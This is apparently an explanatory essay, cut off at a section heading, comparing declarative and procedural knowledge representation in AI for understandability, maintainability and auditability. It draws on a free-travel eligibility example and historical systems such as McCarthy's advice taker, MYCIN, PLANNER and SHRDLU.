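# Does declaratively represented knowledge make AI systems easier to understand and audit than procedural code?

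## What declarative and procedural knowledge are, and what is claimed for them

In artificial intelligence, declarative knowledge is stored as statements that can be true or false, separate from the program that uses them. Procedural knowledge is stored as steps to carry out, so the same code contains both the knowledge and the way it is used. A railway timetable and a commuter's habit of leaving the house at 8:10 may hold the same information about the morning train, but only the timetable would also let a stranger work out the train home.

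AI researchers have argued over declarative and procedural knowledge since 1959, when John McCarthy proposed a program that would work from statements of what is true. Philosophers had a related distinction between knowing how and knowing that. *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (Rapaport, 2001) lists Gilbert Ryle's "Knowing How and Knowing That" first, followed by a 1975 paper on the dispute by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Knowing how and knowing that are not sharply separate even in ordinary speech. Brachman and Levesque (2004) point out in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that someone who knows how to get to a party can put that knowledge into sentences (two blocks past Main Street, turn left), while someone who knows how to play the piano mostly cannot.

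The two main parts of a declarative system are a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which is a general program that draws conclusions from them. An expert system applies a knowledge base to a case to give specialist advice. Many expert systems store their knowledge as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the known facts.

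Brachman and Levesque take from the philosopher Brian Smith a two-part test for whether a system has a knowledge base. An outsider must be able to read its structures as statements about the world, and those structures must cause the system to behave as it does. The second condition matters because text in a program can be readable without affecting what the program does. For example, deleting a programmer's comment doesn't change the program's behavior.

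### Free travel in two forms

Suppose a country gives free travel to people who are 66 or over or registered disabled, unless they live abroad. Ireland has something close to this: gov.ie's *Free Travel Scheme* (2019) covers everyone of 66 or over who lives permanently in the State, and some younger people, among them those who receive Disability Allowance. As separate rules, the simplified version needs three:

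```
Rule 1. If a person is 66 or over,
        that person belongs to a qualifying group.
Rule 2. If a person is registered disabled,
        that person belongs to a qualifying group.
Rule 3. If a person belongs to a qualifying group
        and does not live abroad, that person travels free.
```

As a nested routine, it looks like this:

```
Line 1. if the person lives abroad: answer NO
        otherwise:
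Line 2.    if the person is 66 or over: answer YES
           otherwise:
Line 3.       if the person is registered disabled: answer YES
Line 4.       otherwise: answer NO
```

The routine runs from top to bottom. The rules do nothing until an inference engine applies them, which it can do in either of two directions.

Forward chaining goes from facts to conclusions. Given that Nora is 70 and lives in Cork, the engine finds that the condition of rule 1 holds and adds the fact that Nora belongs to a qualifying group. The conditions of rule 3 now hold too, so it adds the fact that Nora travels free. The engine stops when no rule produces a new fact.

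Backward chaining starts from a goal and looks for the facts needed to prove it. The goal here is to show that Nora travels free. Rule 3 has that conclusion, so its conditions become the new goals. The engine tries rule 1 to establish the qualifying group. That rule needs Nora's age, which is among the facts. The engine keeps replacing goals with smaller ones until it can settle them from the facts or has no more rules to try.

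For simple rules like these, forward and backward chaining give the same answer, but one can take vastly more steps than the other. Brachman and Levesque construct a set of 396 one-condition rules on which plain backward chaining takes around 2¹⁰⁰ steps to determine that a goal cannot be derived. Forward chaining takes time proportional to the size of the rule set.

None of the three rules concludes that somebody does *not* travel free. The engine answers no when it fails to derive yes. It also treats "does not live abroad" as true when it finds no record of the person living abroad. Logicians call this negation as failure, and it suits cases where the facts on file are complete.

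Three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant. With complete files, the two forms agree on all of them:

| 66 or over | Registered disabled | Lives abroad | Rules that fire (forward) | Line that decides | Free travel, in both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 1, 3 | 2 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 2, 3 | 3 | yes |
| no | no | no | none | 4 | no |
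| yes | yes | yes | 1, 2 | 1 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 | no |
| no | no | yes | none | 1 | no |

### Six questions an inspector asks

Since both forms give the same answers, any advantage of one over the other must be in what people can do with it. Someone inspecting the system, whether a programmer fixing it or an outside auditor, will have six questions.

*Where is a given piece of knowledge?* The age limit is in rule 1, and in line 2 of the routine. Both are easy to find in an example this small. But if several programs need the limit, such as a ticket gate and a program that posts out passes, they can all use one knowledge base, whereas separate routines would each contain their own copy of the number 66.

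A reader may want to predict what the system will do in a new case. Suppose a woman of 67, registered disabled, has moved to Spain. Line 1 of the routine gives the answer. A reader of the rules must collect every rule that concludes in free travel and work out how they combine, so the routine is arguably easier to use for this question. A man with no address on file is a harder case. The rules give him free travel because the engine finds no record of residence abroad, but a reader who took rule 3 literally might expect someone to check first. To predict the answer, that reader has to know something about the engine as well as the rules.

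*Which pieces produced this answer?* A trace is a record of the rules or steps that led to a conclusion. Nora's trace contains her age, rule 1 and rule 3. A routine can also log its tests, but a programmer has to add the logging, whereas one tracing facility in an inference engine works for any knowledge base. Brachman and Levesque hold such explanations to a strict standard. In their example, a program answers that grass is green because grass is a form of vegetation and vegetation is green. They justify the word "because" by pointing out that removing either statement would change the answer. A trace does not always meet that standard. If Nora is also registered disabled, a backward-chaining engine may record only rule 1, even though she would still travel free under rule 2 without it.

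A rule's justification is the reason it is correct, as opposed to the fact that the system used it. Neither form gives a justification for the age of 66. According to the Oireachtas (2010), the Irish parliament, the real scheme's age limit was in line with the State Pension age, which the government then planned to raise to 67 in 2021 and 68 in 2028. The government left the effect on other welfare schemes for later consideration. In September 2025, gov.ie still gave 66 as the age for free travel. An inspector who had only the rule could not tell whether a change in the pension age would make that number out of date.

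*Can someone change one piece without side effects?* In July 2024 Ireland extended the scheme to people over 17 and under 66 whom a doctor certifies as unfit to drive for at least 12 months. In the declarative version this is one more rule that leads to the qualifying group, and rule 3 applies the residence condition to it automatically. In the routine, the new test has to go below line 1, because above it the test would give passes to people living abroad. Advocates of declarative form have this sort of case in mind. But the new rule and rule 1 both depend on the age 66. If the age in rule 1 later rises to 67 and nobody changes the new rule, a 66-year-old who is unfit to drive will be too young for rule 1 and too old for the new rule.

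*Can an inspector rule out a given outcome?* Suppose the law requires that nobody living abroad ever travels free. Line 1 of the routine guarantees this, because nothing below it runs for such a person. Rule 3 contains the same condition, but it guarantees the outcome only if no other rule grants free travel. A later rule granting free travel to all war veterans would break the guarantee without changing rule 3. The auditor therefore needs the whole knowledge base and assurance that nothing is missing from it. Testing every case is feasible with three yes-or-no facts, which give eight cases, but forty such facts would give about a trillion.

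### Understanding, maintaining and auditing

People who praise declarative systems often treat three different properties as one. Understandability is how well a person can describe the knowledge in a system and predict what the system will do. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can correct or extend the system. Auditability is how well someone other than the builder can check the system against a stated requirement.

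The free-travel example shows that a system can be easy to understand but hard to maintain, or easy to maintain but hard to understand. Anyone can understand the four-line routine, but if an agency has pasted it into thirty programs, raising the age means finding and changing all thirty copies. Now suppose someone replaces every name in the rules with a code, so that rule 1 reads "if A7 is at least P2, then Q4". The engine gives the same answers as before, and a clerk told to raise P2 by one can do so safely in a single place without knowing what P2 means.

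An auditor can also check a system without understanding how it works. Someone who has not read a line of either version can feed in all eight kinds of applicant and confirm that nobody abroad gets a pass. Conversely, every reader can understand the rule "if a person is in genuine need, that person travels free", but no auditor could check it until somebody defined genuine need.

### A difference of degree

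How declarative a system is depends on how its engine treats the text as well as on the text. A strict standard comes from Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*: a declarative statement expresses a fact with no indication of how to reason with it, a property they call "use-free expression". Many working rule systems fall short of that. Here is the free-travel policy again, for an engine that fires the first rule that applies and then stops:

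```
If a person lives abroad, refuse.
If a person is 66 or over, grant.
If a person is registered disabled, grant.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

This looks like a list of rules and gives correct answers, but it is the nested routine in a different layout, because it still depends on order. The second rule is false as a statement about the policy, since many people over 66 live abroad and don't qualify. It works only because the first rule is checked before it. If the two were swapped, pensioners in Spain would travel free.

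Brachman and Levesque describe taking the first applicable rule as one of the most common ways to choose between competing rules. Other engines prefer the most specific rule, or the one that matches the newest facts. Each of these policies is control knowledge, meaning knowledge of what to do or consider next rather than of what is true, and someone who reads only the rules will not find it. The order of conditions inside a rule can matter as well, as it did in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. To find Sally's American cousins, an engine can list her cousins and check which are American, or list Americans and check which are her cousins. Brachman and Levesque observe that the two orders are logically equivalent but that the first is much better, since Sally has far fewer cousins than there are Americans.

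The distinction also blurs because a program can serve as data. A second program could read the free-travel routine, follow every path through it and print the table of eight cases. Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules, is by design on the border between declarative and procedural. *Some simple examples*, a set of teaching notes on the language, says that Prolog programs "simply are knowledge bases".

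Brachman and Levesque would not go so far. They compare two short programs that print a colour for snow, grass and the sky. In one, the line about snow is an instruction to print "It's white." In the other, a line states that snow is white and a separate, general rule does the printing. Both programs are written in Prolog and behave identically, but on their account only the second has a knowledge base. This distinction seems more useful because it is a matter of degree, depending on how much of a system's behaviour follows from statements that a reader can judge true or false one by one.

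### A weak claim and a strong one

Brachman and Levesque list four things that a knowledge base makes easier: giving the system new tasks that draw on what it already holds, extending its behaviour by adding a statement, correcting a fault by finding the false statement, and explaining an answer. These have in common that such a system "can structurally isolate reasons for particular behaviour", as their lecture slides (2005) put it. In their textbook, they concede that looking facts up and reasoning with them slows a system down, and they say there is no definitive answer yet on whether the approach is worth it. They suspect that it is worthwhile when nobody can specify in advance what the knowledge will be for.

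The weak claim for declarative form is that, if two systems do the same job and are built with the same care, the one that stores its knowledge as separate statements will be easier to understand, change and check. The strong claim is that once the knowledge is written as facts and rules, an inspector can answer all six questions from these alone.

The free-travel rules already pose some difficulty for the strong form of the claim, because they contain no reason for the number 66. A defender can fairly reply that this can be fixed by adding a statement that the free-travel age equals the State Pension age, which would help the next person who has to decide whether to change the number. But this changes the claim to say that declarative form is enough provided somebody has written down everything an inspector will need, and declarative form does not guarantee that anybody has.

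No single example can settle the weak form, because "easier" is a matter of degree. Davis and colleagues similarly argue that any notation people use to tell a machine about the world should be judged by how easy it is to use, and that showing something is possible in principle is not enough. The comparison should also be between equally tidy systems, because a tidy system of either kind will do better than a tangled one of the other kind on most of the six questions.

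## The case for stating knowledge as facts and rules

The case for declarative form began as an argument about how to instruct machines. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958; proceedings published 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would solve problems by drawing conclusions from sentences in a formal language. McCarthy expected its main advantage to be that people could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of the program. He later described the paper as probably the first on logical AI, in which a computer stores information in logical form.

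McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, and the car is at home too. Sixteen premises record these facts and more general ones, such as that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The advice taker would deduce eight propositions from them, the last being an instruction to walk from the desk to the car. If the car were at a garage, its owner would only have to correct one statement. McCarthy had not written the program yet, so the example illustrates what he hoped for but doesn't test it.

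McCarthy ultimately wanted a machine that learns. Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, but McCarthy thought no scheme of the time could discover an abstract strategic principle of the game. One alternative was to let a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, coded as ordinary programs or as networks of artificial nerve cells. But he argued that small, interesting changes of behaviour have no simple expression in those codes. He compared this approach to introducing mutations into a set of blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. He concluded that people must be able to tell a program something before it can learn it, so he first worked on how to tell programs things.

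### McCarthy's two lists

*Programs with Common Sense* briefly lists the advantages of each way of instructing a machine. Imperative sentences, or commands, have two advantages. The machine carries out the procedure faster because it is already laid out, and the person writing it can start with the machine in a basic state, without assuming it has any earlier knowledge.

Declarative sentences have four advantages. First, they can use what the machine already holds. Second, they have logical consequences, so the machine can work out some of what the instructor leaves unsaid. Third, their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes it easier "to have after-thoughts". The free-travel rule for people who are unfit to drive was such an after-thought, and it could go anywhere in the list. Fourth, their effect depends less on the previous state of the system, so the instructor needs to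 know less about it.

These advantages all concern the person giving the instructions or the speed of the machine. McCarthy does not discuss people who read the system to understand it, or outsiders who check it against a requirement. He mentions display devices for communicating with people but does not develop the idea. He also does not mention readers or auditors in *Discussion of the Paper*, where he replies to Bar-Hillel's attack on the reasoning in the airport example.

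The last advantage on his list works against auditing. An instructor who needs to know little about the system can add a statement without reading the others, and may never notice that it breaks a guarantee, as the rule for war veterans would in the free-travel example.

### How readers came into the argument

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson later made a broader case in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He credited McCarthy with three claims for declarative knowledge: a machine can use it for purposes its designer did not foresee, people can modify it more easily than knowledge in programs, and it helps the machine communicate with people and other machines. In McCarthy's original paper, communication was mostly from the instructor to the machine.

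In the 1970s dispute between declarativists and proceduralists, the proceduralists claimed that people could understand the reasoning process more easily in their systems, according to *Representation of Knowledge*, a chapter of an AI handbook (Barr and Davidson, 1980). The chapter lists the declarativists' claimed advantages as flexibility, economy, completeness, the certainty of deductions and ease of modification. Yet it recommends production rules partly because they help people understand and modify systems with large amounts of knowledge. By the mid-1980s, some builders of expert systems treated it as a basic tenet that users understand declarative knowledge more easily.

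Put together from several writers, the argument has four premises:

1. Each statement has a meaning that does not depend on how a program uses it.
2. A person can therefore read a statement, judge whether it is true and replace it, without dealing with the others.
3. One statement can serve several purposes.
4. A general engine can report which statements it used to reach an answer.

### Meaning without a program

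The idea that a statement has a meaning apart from its use comes from logic. Patrick Hayes defended it in his 1977 paper "In Defence of Logic". He argued that a notation for knowledge needs an account of what its expressions mean, and that logic has the tools to give one.

An *interpretation* assigns an object in the world to each name and a relation to each relation symbol. Under a given interpretation, every sentence is either true or false. An interpretation that makes all the sentences in a knowledge base Δ true is a *model* of Δ. If every model of Δ also makes a further sentence φ true, then Δ *entails* φ, which logicians write Δ ⊨ φ. None of these definitions refers to a program. The notation Δ ⊢ φ means that some sequence of inference steps derives φ from Δ. Inference rules are *sound* if Δ entails everything they derive from it.

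If a sound engine produces a false answer, at least one of the statements it used must be false, so anyone looking for the fault needs to check only those statements. Soundness does not make the statements true, however. Davis and colleagues stress that every description of the natural world leaves something out, so a system that reasons long enough and broadly enough about that world will make mistakes no matter how carefully it draws its conclusions.

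Davis and colleagues also think Hayes's idea of representation is too narrow. They quote his remark that most of frames "is just a new syntax for first-order logic". Frames are a notation that describes things by their typical features, with slots for a dog's breed and owner, for example. Davis and colleagues accept that this notation overlaps with logic, but point out that notations also differ in what they lead people to notice. MYCIN's rules connect symptoms to diseases, whereas INTERNIST, another medical program, describes typical cases of each disease and matches patients against them. A doctor reading both would get a different picture of diagnosis from each, and a theory of truth conditions alone doesn't explain why.

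### Reading, judging and replacing a statement

A statement can have an exact meaning and still be hard to read, as the free-travel rules are when codes replace the names. Nilsson points out that the objects and relations the designer had in mind may not appear anywhere in the system. A reader then has to learn them from the names, from documents or from the designer.

Wording matters even when the names are good. Rule 3 of the free-travel system grants free travel to a person who belongs to a qualifying group and does not live abroad. In standard logic, that is equivalent to "Either the person does not belong to a qualifying group, or the person lives abroad, or the person travels free." Few people would find that version as easy to follow. Davis and colleagues make the same observation with symbols. X₁ ∧ X₂ ∧ X₃ → X₄ suggests that three conditions together establish X₄, but the equivalent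 ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃ ∨ X₄ no longer suggests this.

For this reason they treat human expression as a separate role of a representation, which gives people a language for telling the machine, and perhaps one another, about the world. In a footnote they consider machines that invent their own representations, and conclude that if people could not understand these, the machines could not tell people what they know or explain their conclusions. This argument takes the human reader into account, which McCarthy's had not.

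The claim about replacing a statement rests on modularity, meaning that someone can add, change or delete one piece with limited and predictable effects on the rest. Barr and Davidson give the example of a large program that lacks modularity, in which procedures A and B both call procedure X. When a programmer changes X so that it works properly for A, it stops working properly for B. To change such a program safely, the programmer must understand how all its pieces interact. A fact is easier to modify if its meaning is clear when someone enters or removes it.

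That argument is persuasive about procedures that call one another, but a rule can also affect other rules through the facts it adds. Barr and Davidson say only that "in theory at least" a production system keeps such interactions to a minimum.

### One statement, several uses

McCarthy put this claim briefly in a later paper that Nilsson quotes: "Sentences can be true in much wider contexts than specific programs can be useful." The logician Kowalski similarly argued that a poor formalism can restrict the uses of the knowledge people put into it, and that logic is the least restrictive choice.

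Barr and Davidson give the example of an operating system deciding whose job to run next. The knowledge behind that decision is usually buried in a lot of code. If the designers wrote it as a list of priority rules instead, both programmers and the system itself could access it directly. Similarly, different parts of MYCIN used the same rules to make diagnoses, explain them and help expert physicians add new rules.

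### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. It used backward chaining from goals such as identifying a bacterium, and printed questions for the doctor along the way.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the program could explain its rules as well as run them. Every rule used terms from a library of only 60. The conclusion of Rule 9, written in the programming language Lisp, is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. A template gives the role of each item after the word CONCLUDE: the organism, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the rule's conditions, and the strength of the conclusion if those conditions definitely hold.

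With such templates, MYCIN could translate the rule into English: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN generated the translation from the same rule it ran, so the translation could not go out of date as a programmer's comment can. The program could also search for every rule whose conclusion is *Neisseria*.

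MYCIN also recorded each consultation in a history tree. Each node contained a goal and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule depended on something the program had not yet determined, that became a new goal lower in the tree.

In one sample session, MYCIN is trying to identify an organism. To do that it is trying rule 3, which depends on the organism's category, and to find the category it is trying this rule:

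```
Rule 37. If the organism is gram-negative,
         and it is rod-shaped,
         and it can grow with or without oxygen,
         and the patient caught the infection outside hospital,
         then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs
         to the Enterobacteriaceae.
```

The program has the first three facts and prints its fifteenth question, which asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY instead of answering. "Why" could mean several things, so the program first restates the question in one fixed sense, as asking why it is important to find this out. It then goes up the tree from the current goal to the rule that needs the answer, and from that rule to the goal it serves. It sorts the rule's conditions into those already settled and those still open. It replies that the answer will help determine the category, that three conditions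 of rule 37 already hold, and that if the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

Typing WHY again moves the explanation up another level. The category matters because rule 3 uses it to work out the organism's identity.

HOW goes in the other direction, from a goal to the evidence for it. Each line of an explanation has a number, so the user can type HOW and the number of the line about oxygen. The program looks up that goal and reports that rule 27 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and 0.2 that it grows only without it. When the user asks HOW about the stain, the program has no rule to report, so it replies that the user supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

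Users could ask similar questions after the consultation. When asked how it had arrived at *E. coli*, MYCIN listed three rules that had brought the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74, as well as the user's earlier suggestion of *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3.

A session printed in Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) shows how a trace can lead a reader to a questionable rule. The user asks whether the program considered that the patient might be taking steroids. The program replies that rule 543 could have used this, but that it had already concluded from two other rules that the patient had not received them. Under the first, a patient whose defences against infection are not compromised is definitely not immunosuppressed. Under the second, rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids. A doctor who doubts the second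 inference can dispute rule 395 without rejecting the whole program.

Scott and colleagues say that printing a rule is a sufficient explanation only if the information in it "adequately shows why an action was taken". Clancey later argued that many of MYCIN's rules did not meet that condition.

The explanations also depended on some procedural code. MYCIN could translate its rules into English, but it could not read the program that applied them. Its builders put their knowledge of that program into separate routines, each answering one type of question. If someone changed how the program chose rules, the translations would still be correct, but these routines might still describe the old method.

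### Why its designers preferred rules to statistics

Many medical programs of MYCIN's time were Bayesian. They started from how common each disease was and adjusted the probabilities according to how often each disease produced the patient's findings. Clancey writes that these programs did not try to reproduce an expert's steps and that their users found them hard to understand. MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted a simple, uniform format that people could easily modify. According to Clancey, they also believed that users would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice.

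Scott and colleagues confirm that explanation was part of MYCIN's original design, intended to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive". Clancey cites several formal evaluations in which MYCIN did well at diagnosing infections, so the choice of rules did not prevent good performance. But good diagnoses are not evidence of how much its users understood.

The preference for rules over statistics supports declarative form less than it may seem to, because a Bayesian program is also fairly declarative by the definitions used here. It applies one general formula to many statements that can be true or false, such as that a disease causes fever in 90% of patients. MYCIN's rules had numbers in them too, and a doctor who asked why rule 37 had a strength of 0.8 and not 0.6 would get no answer. The rules added a series of intermediate conclusions in a doctor's own vocabulary.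 If MYCIN was easier to follow than its rivals, that vocabulary may be as much the reason as the separation of knowledge from program.

### What the case promises an inspector

The case is much stronger for some of the six questions from the free-travel example than for others. It is most concrete for locating knowledge and tracing an answer, because MYCIN did both.

Predicting what the system will do is harder, because a reader can in principle work out everything the statements entail, but the machine acts on what its engine has derived so far. Nilsson imagines a robot that paints an object green if its memory contains a sentence classifying the object as a box. Its memory holds statements that everything blue is a box and that object G17 is blue. Together these entail that G17 is a box, but the robot won't paint it until the engine has added that conclusion to memory.

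Unlike testing, logic can let an auditor rule out an outcome. The auditor looks for one interpretation that makes every statement in the knowledge base true and the unwanted conclusion false. If one exists, the knowledge base does not entail that conclusion, and a sound engine will never derive it. This guarantee does not extend to systems like MYCIN because, as Davis and colleagues note, their rules capture an expert's guesses, which need not be logically sound.

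| Question | What advocates promise | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Where is a given piece of knowledge? | In one statement that several programs can share | People have kept it in one place and named it clearly |
| What will the system do in a new case? | Whatever follows from the statements | The engine draws the conclusions that the reader expects |
| Which pieces produced this answer? | The engine can list them | The trace includes every statement that mattered |
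| Why is a piece correct? | No general promise | Somebody has written the reason down |
| Can someone change one piece without side effects? | Usually, and with little knowledge of the rest | Other statements do not depend on it in hidden ways |
| Can an inspector rule out a given outcome? | Yes, by proof | The inference is sound and the inspector has the whole knowledge base |

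## The case for putting knowledge into procedures

The main objection to storing knowledge as separate facts dates from the first proposal to do so, McCarthy's advice taker. In the discussion after McCarthy presented it, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the ones it needed as premises. The airport example avoided this problem because McCarthy had picked the premises himself. Bar-Hillel remarked that people often have trouble finding the relevant premises too. He did not think any program could determine which of all the facts in the universe are relevant to an arbitrary problem.

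Bar-Hillel also thought the reasoning was unsound. McCarthy had used the rule that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. Bar-Hillel took "at" to mean something like "right next to", and pointed out that the rule would then put everything right next to everything else. McCarthy replied that "at" stood only for the relation between a place and a larger place around it, and that he had never meant the example as a practical problem. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he believed the conceptual difficulties were already present at this small scale, and that once someone had solved them it would be easy to add the complexity.

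By 1974 that looked too optimistic. Winograd (1974) said in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that systems based on predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic, could usually handle fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten. He estimated that doubling the number of facts squares the running time, so a proof that took a thousand steps would take a million. Later theorem provers do far better, but faster computers alone don't remove the problem, as the rule set that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps shows.

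### Facts without instructions

Marvin Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, objected to any system that completely separates specific facts from general rules of inference, as a design with a knowledge base and an inference engine does. He thought each fact needs to come with knowledge about how to use it and when not to. In a purely logical system, a new axiom can only add to the conclusions that follow, so no axiom can block a conclusion that the others imply.

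One of Minsky's examples resembles the one that had troubled Bar-Hillel. People would like to say that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. In a long row of houses, each near the next, that rule eventually implies that the first house is near one in another town. A logician can patch this by defining, say, five grades of nearness, so that two steps of the first grade give one of the second. Minsky wanted to be free to try something more direct, such as an instruction to stop after three links unless there is a good reason to go on, which is control knowledge that a purely logical system has no place for.

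Minsky also told of a famous mathematician who was warned that the next step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and replied that he would not take that step. Minsky thought much ordinary knowledge likewise consists of knowing when an approximation is safe or an action unwise, which is closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing that a statement is true.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the free-travel rules. Their engine uses negation as failure, so adding the fact that Nora has moved to Spain removes the conclusion that she travels free. Minsky recommended a similar method for crossing the road. Nobody can prove that no car is coming, but a program can make a limited attempt to prove that one *is* coming, and cross if the attempt fails. Somebody still has to decide how long the program should look, which can't be determined from the facts about cars.

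His MIT colleagues Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, described intelligence as the ability to use large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways. A linguist can stop after stating a rule of grammar, but an AI researcher must also show how a program could use the rule to understand a sentence in a reasonable time. They said a decade of experience had shown uniform search to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that require a lot of knowledge.

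Goldstein and Papert illustrate the problem with a children's story. Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday, and Janet chooses a top. Penny objects that Jack already has a top and will make Janet take it back. Readers understand that "it" is the new top, and a program could work this out from two general facts: shops exchange goods in good condition, and new, unused things are in good condition. Goldstein and Papert grant that such facts take up less memory, are easier to update and are more modular. But the program would first have to recognise that the sentence called for knowledge of shops, and then choose among the many similar facts in a large collection.

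Eugene Charniak had dealt with this in 1972 by attaching knowledge to the situations that call for it. In his model, a mention of a birthday sets up several small procedures called demons, each of which waits for a likely development. One waits for a sign that the recipient won't want a present, then interprets "take it back" as referring to the new top. This removes the search, but only for developments that somebody foresaw. Goldstein and Papert acknowledge that they could not yet explain how such a system could understand a new situation.

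### One fact about blocks, written twice

With the programming language PLANNER, Carl Hewitt tried to combine facts with instructions for using them while keeping some of the flexibility of logic. *PLANNER* (Hewitt, 1969) describes a language that can make deductions but subordinates them to a control structure for efficiency. The title of a later paper, *Procedural Embedding of Knowledge in Planner* (Hewitt, 1971), names the general idea. Procedures in an ordinary program call each other by name, but a PLANNER procedure could instead give a pattern describing the result it needed, and the system would look for procedures declared to produce that result.

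In Tokyo, Winograd wrote the same fact about toy blocks in both forms. The fact is that if X is on Z and Z is on Y, then X is on Y. In logic it is:

∀x,y,z (On(x,z) ∧ On(z,y)) → On(x,y)

In PLANNER it becomes what the language calls a theorem, although it is really a small procedure:

```
(CONSEQUENT (X Y Z) (ON ?X ?Y)
    (GOAL (ON ?X ?Z))
    (GOAL (ON ?Z ?Y)))
```

The first line ends with the pattern for the result, and the other two lines are steps. Suppose the stored facts are (ON A B) and (ON B C), and a program sets the goal (ON A C). PLANNER finds no such fact, so it searches for a theorem with a matching pattern and finds this one, with A for X and C for Y. The first step finds something that A is on, which gives B for Z. The second step checks that B is on C, which is a stored fact, so the goal succeeds. If the second step had failed, PLANNER would have gone back and tried another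 value for Z.

Unlike the logical sentence, the PLANNER version includes advice to use the fact only when something needs to establish that one block is on another, and to start by finding what the upper block is on. This advice limits its uses. The logical sentence implies that if A is on B but not on C, then B is not on C, but the PLANNER theorem will never produce that conclusion. It also does nothing when a new fact arrives. PLANNER has a second kind of theorem for that, which the programmer must write separately.

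Winograd gives another theorem with the same pattern, (ON ?X ?Y), whose steps are instead to clear the top of Y, grasp X, move to Y and let go. The goal (ON A C) can therefore call either a procedure that checks whether A is on C or one that puts it there. A programmer can attach a recommendation to the goal to specify which to use. Without that recommendation, PLANNER may try both, and someone who reads only the goal cannot tell whether the program is checking a fact or about to move a block.

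### A procedural program that explained itself

SHRDLU, which Winograd wrote at MIT, held typed conversations about toy blocks that a simulated robot arm could move. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* describes how it combined stored facts, such as that block B1 is red, with a large body of knowledge written as procedures. Its procedure for grasping a block first checks that the arm can move the block, then checks whether the hand is already holding it. If the hand is holding a different block, the procedure sets the goal of getting rid of the held block, which leads to the goal of putting it on the table, and so on down to a movement of the hand.

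The program used these nested goals to answer questions about its actions. When asked why it had put B2 on the table, it went up one level and answered that it was to get rid of B2. When asked why it had wanted to get rid of B2, it went up another level and answered that it was to grasp B1. In the published dialogue, a series of such questions ends with the answer "Because you asked me to." To answer "how" questions, the program went down a level and listed the goals it had pursued along the way.

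MYCIN answered WHY and HOW questions in much the same way as SHRDLU, so a useful trace does not require declarative rules. SHRDLU did depend on PLANNER's standard form for expressing what the program was trying to achieve with each goal. A user would learn much less from a list of the subroutines that an ordinary program had called.

The dialogue also shows a limit of procedures. When the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU replies, "I don't know." Winograd explains that the scene contained no example and that the system could not examine its own programs, even though these determined what it could do. When next asked to stack up two pyramids, SHRDLU tries and fails. It could run its procedures but not reason about them, so it had to attempt the task to find out that it couldn't do it.

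### What a reader can follow

Proceduralists also argued that steps are easier to follow because a reader can see their order. Linguists usually write a grammar as a set of rules, which a separate process applies. In the Tokyo lectures, Winograd points out that this process can be complicated, with several phases and special "traffic rules" about which grammar rules to apply first. None of this appears in the grammar rules themselves. SHRDLU's grammar was itself a program, so a reader could see the order in the code. When the program reached the word "and", for example, it looked for another phrase like the one it had just found. For a very simple grammar, Winograd saw little difference between the two forms.

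This is a good argument about predicting what a system will do, but Winograd's overall comparison was much less favourable to programs:

| | Predicate calculus | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Good: each fact is valid whatever else is in the system | Often bad: changing one subroutine can affect many others |
| Generality | High: the notation suits any subject | Low: a program does only what its author planned |
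| Efficiency | Very low | As high as possible, since no time goes on deciding what to do next |
| Naturalness | "A matter of taste" | Low for most subjects |

Winograd used "naturalness" to mean how easily a person can add knowledge, so he was thinking more of people who write the system than of people who read it. Some people, usually with mathematical training, found predicate calculus very natural, while others found it quite difficult. He thought it was much easier to say that all dogs are animals than to write a program that uses this knowledge effectively. He therefore considered programs clearly better only in efficiency.

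One of his own examples, a routine that prints the date at the top of a schedule, shows how a reader can follow every step of a program and still miss its meaning. The date arrives as a number such as 032274. The routine divides this by 10,000 to get 3, subtracts 30,000, divides the remaining 2274 by 100 to get 22, and has 74 left over. The arithmetic is easy, but a reader learns only from a comment that it decodes a six-digit date. If someone supplied 22 March 1974 with the year first, as 740322, the routine would look for month number 74.

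Winograd was already designing a frame notation that would store facts and attach procedures to them where useful. He returned to the dispute in his 1975 paper, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". Goldstein and Papert also doubted that one form was clearer for every purpose. They compared SHRDLU's grammar with one that William Woods wrote as a network of states, and noted that the two methods can compute the same things. They thought the critical question was which is clearer for the job at hand. They reported no tests of readers, so this part of the case rests on the judgement of people who built such systems.

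### Logic plus control

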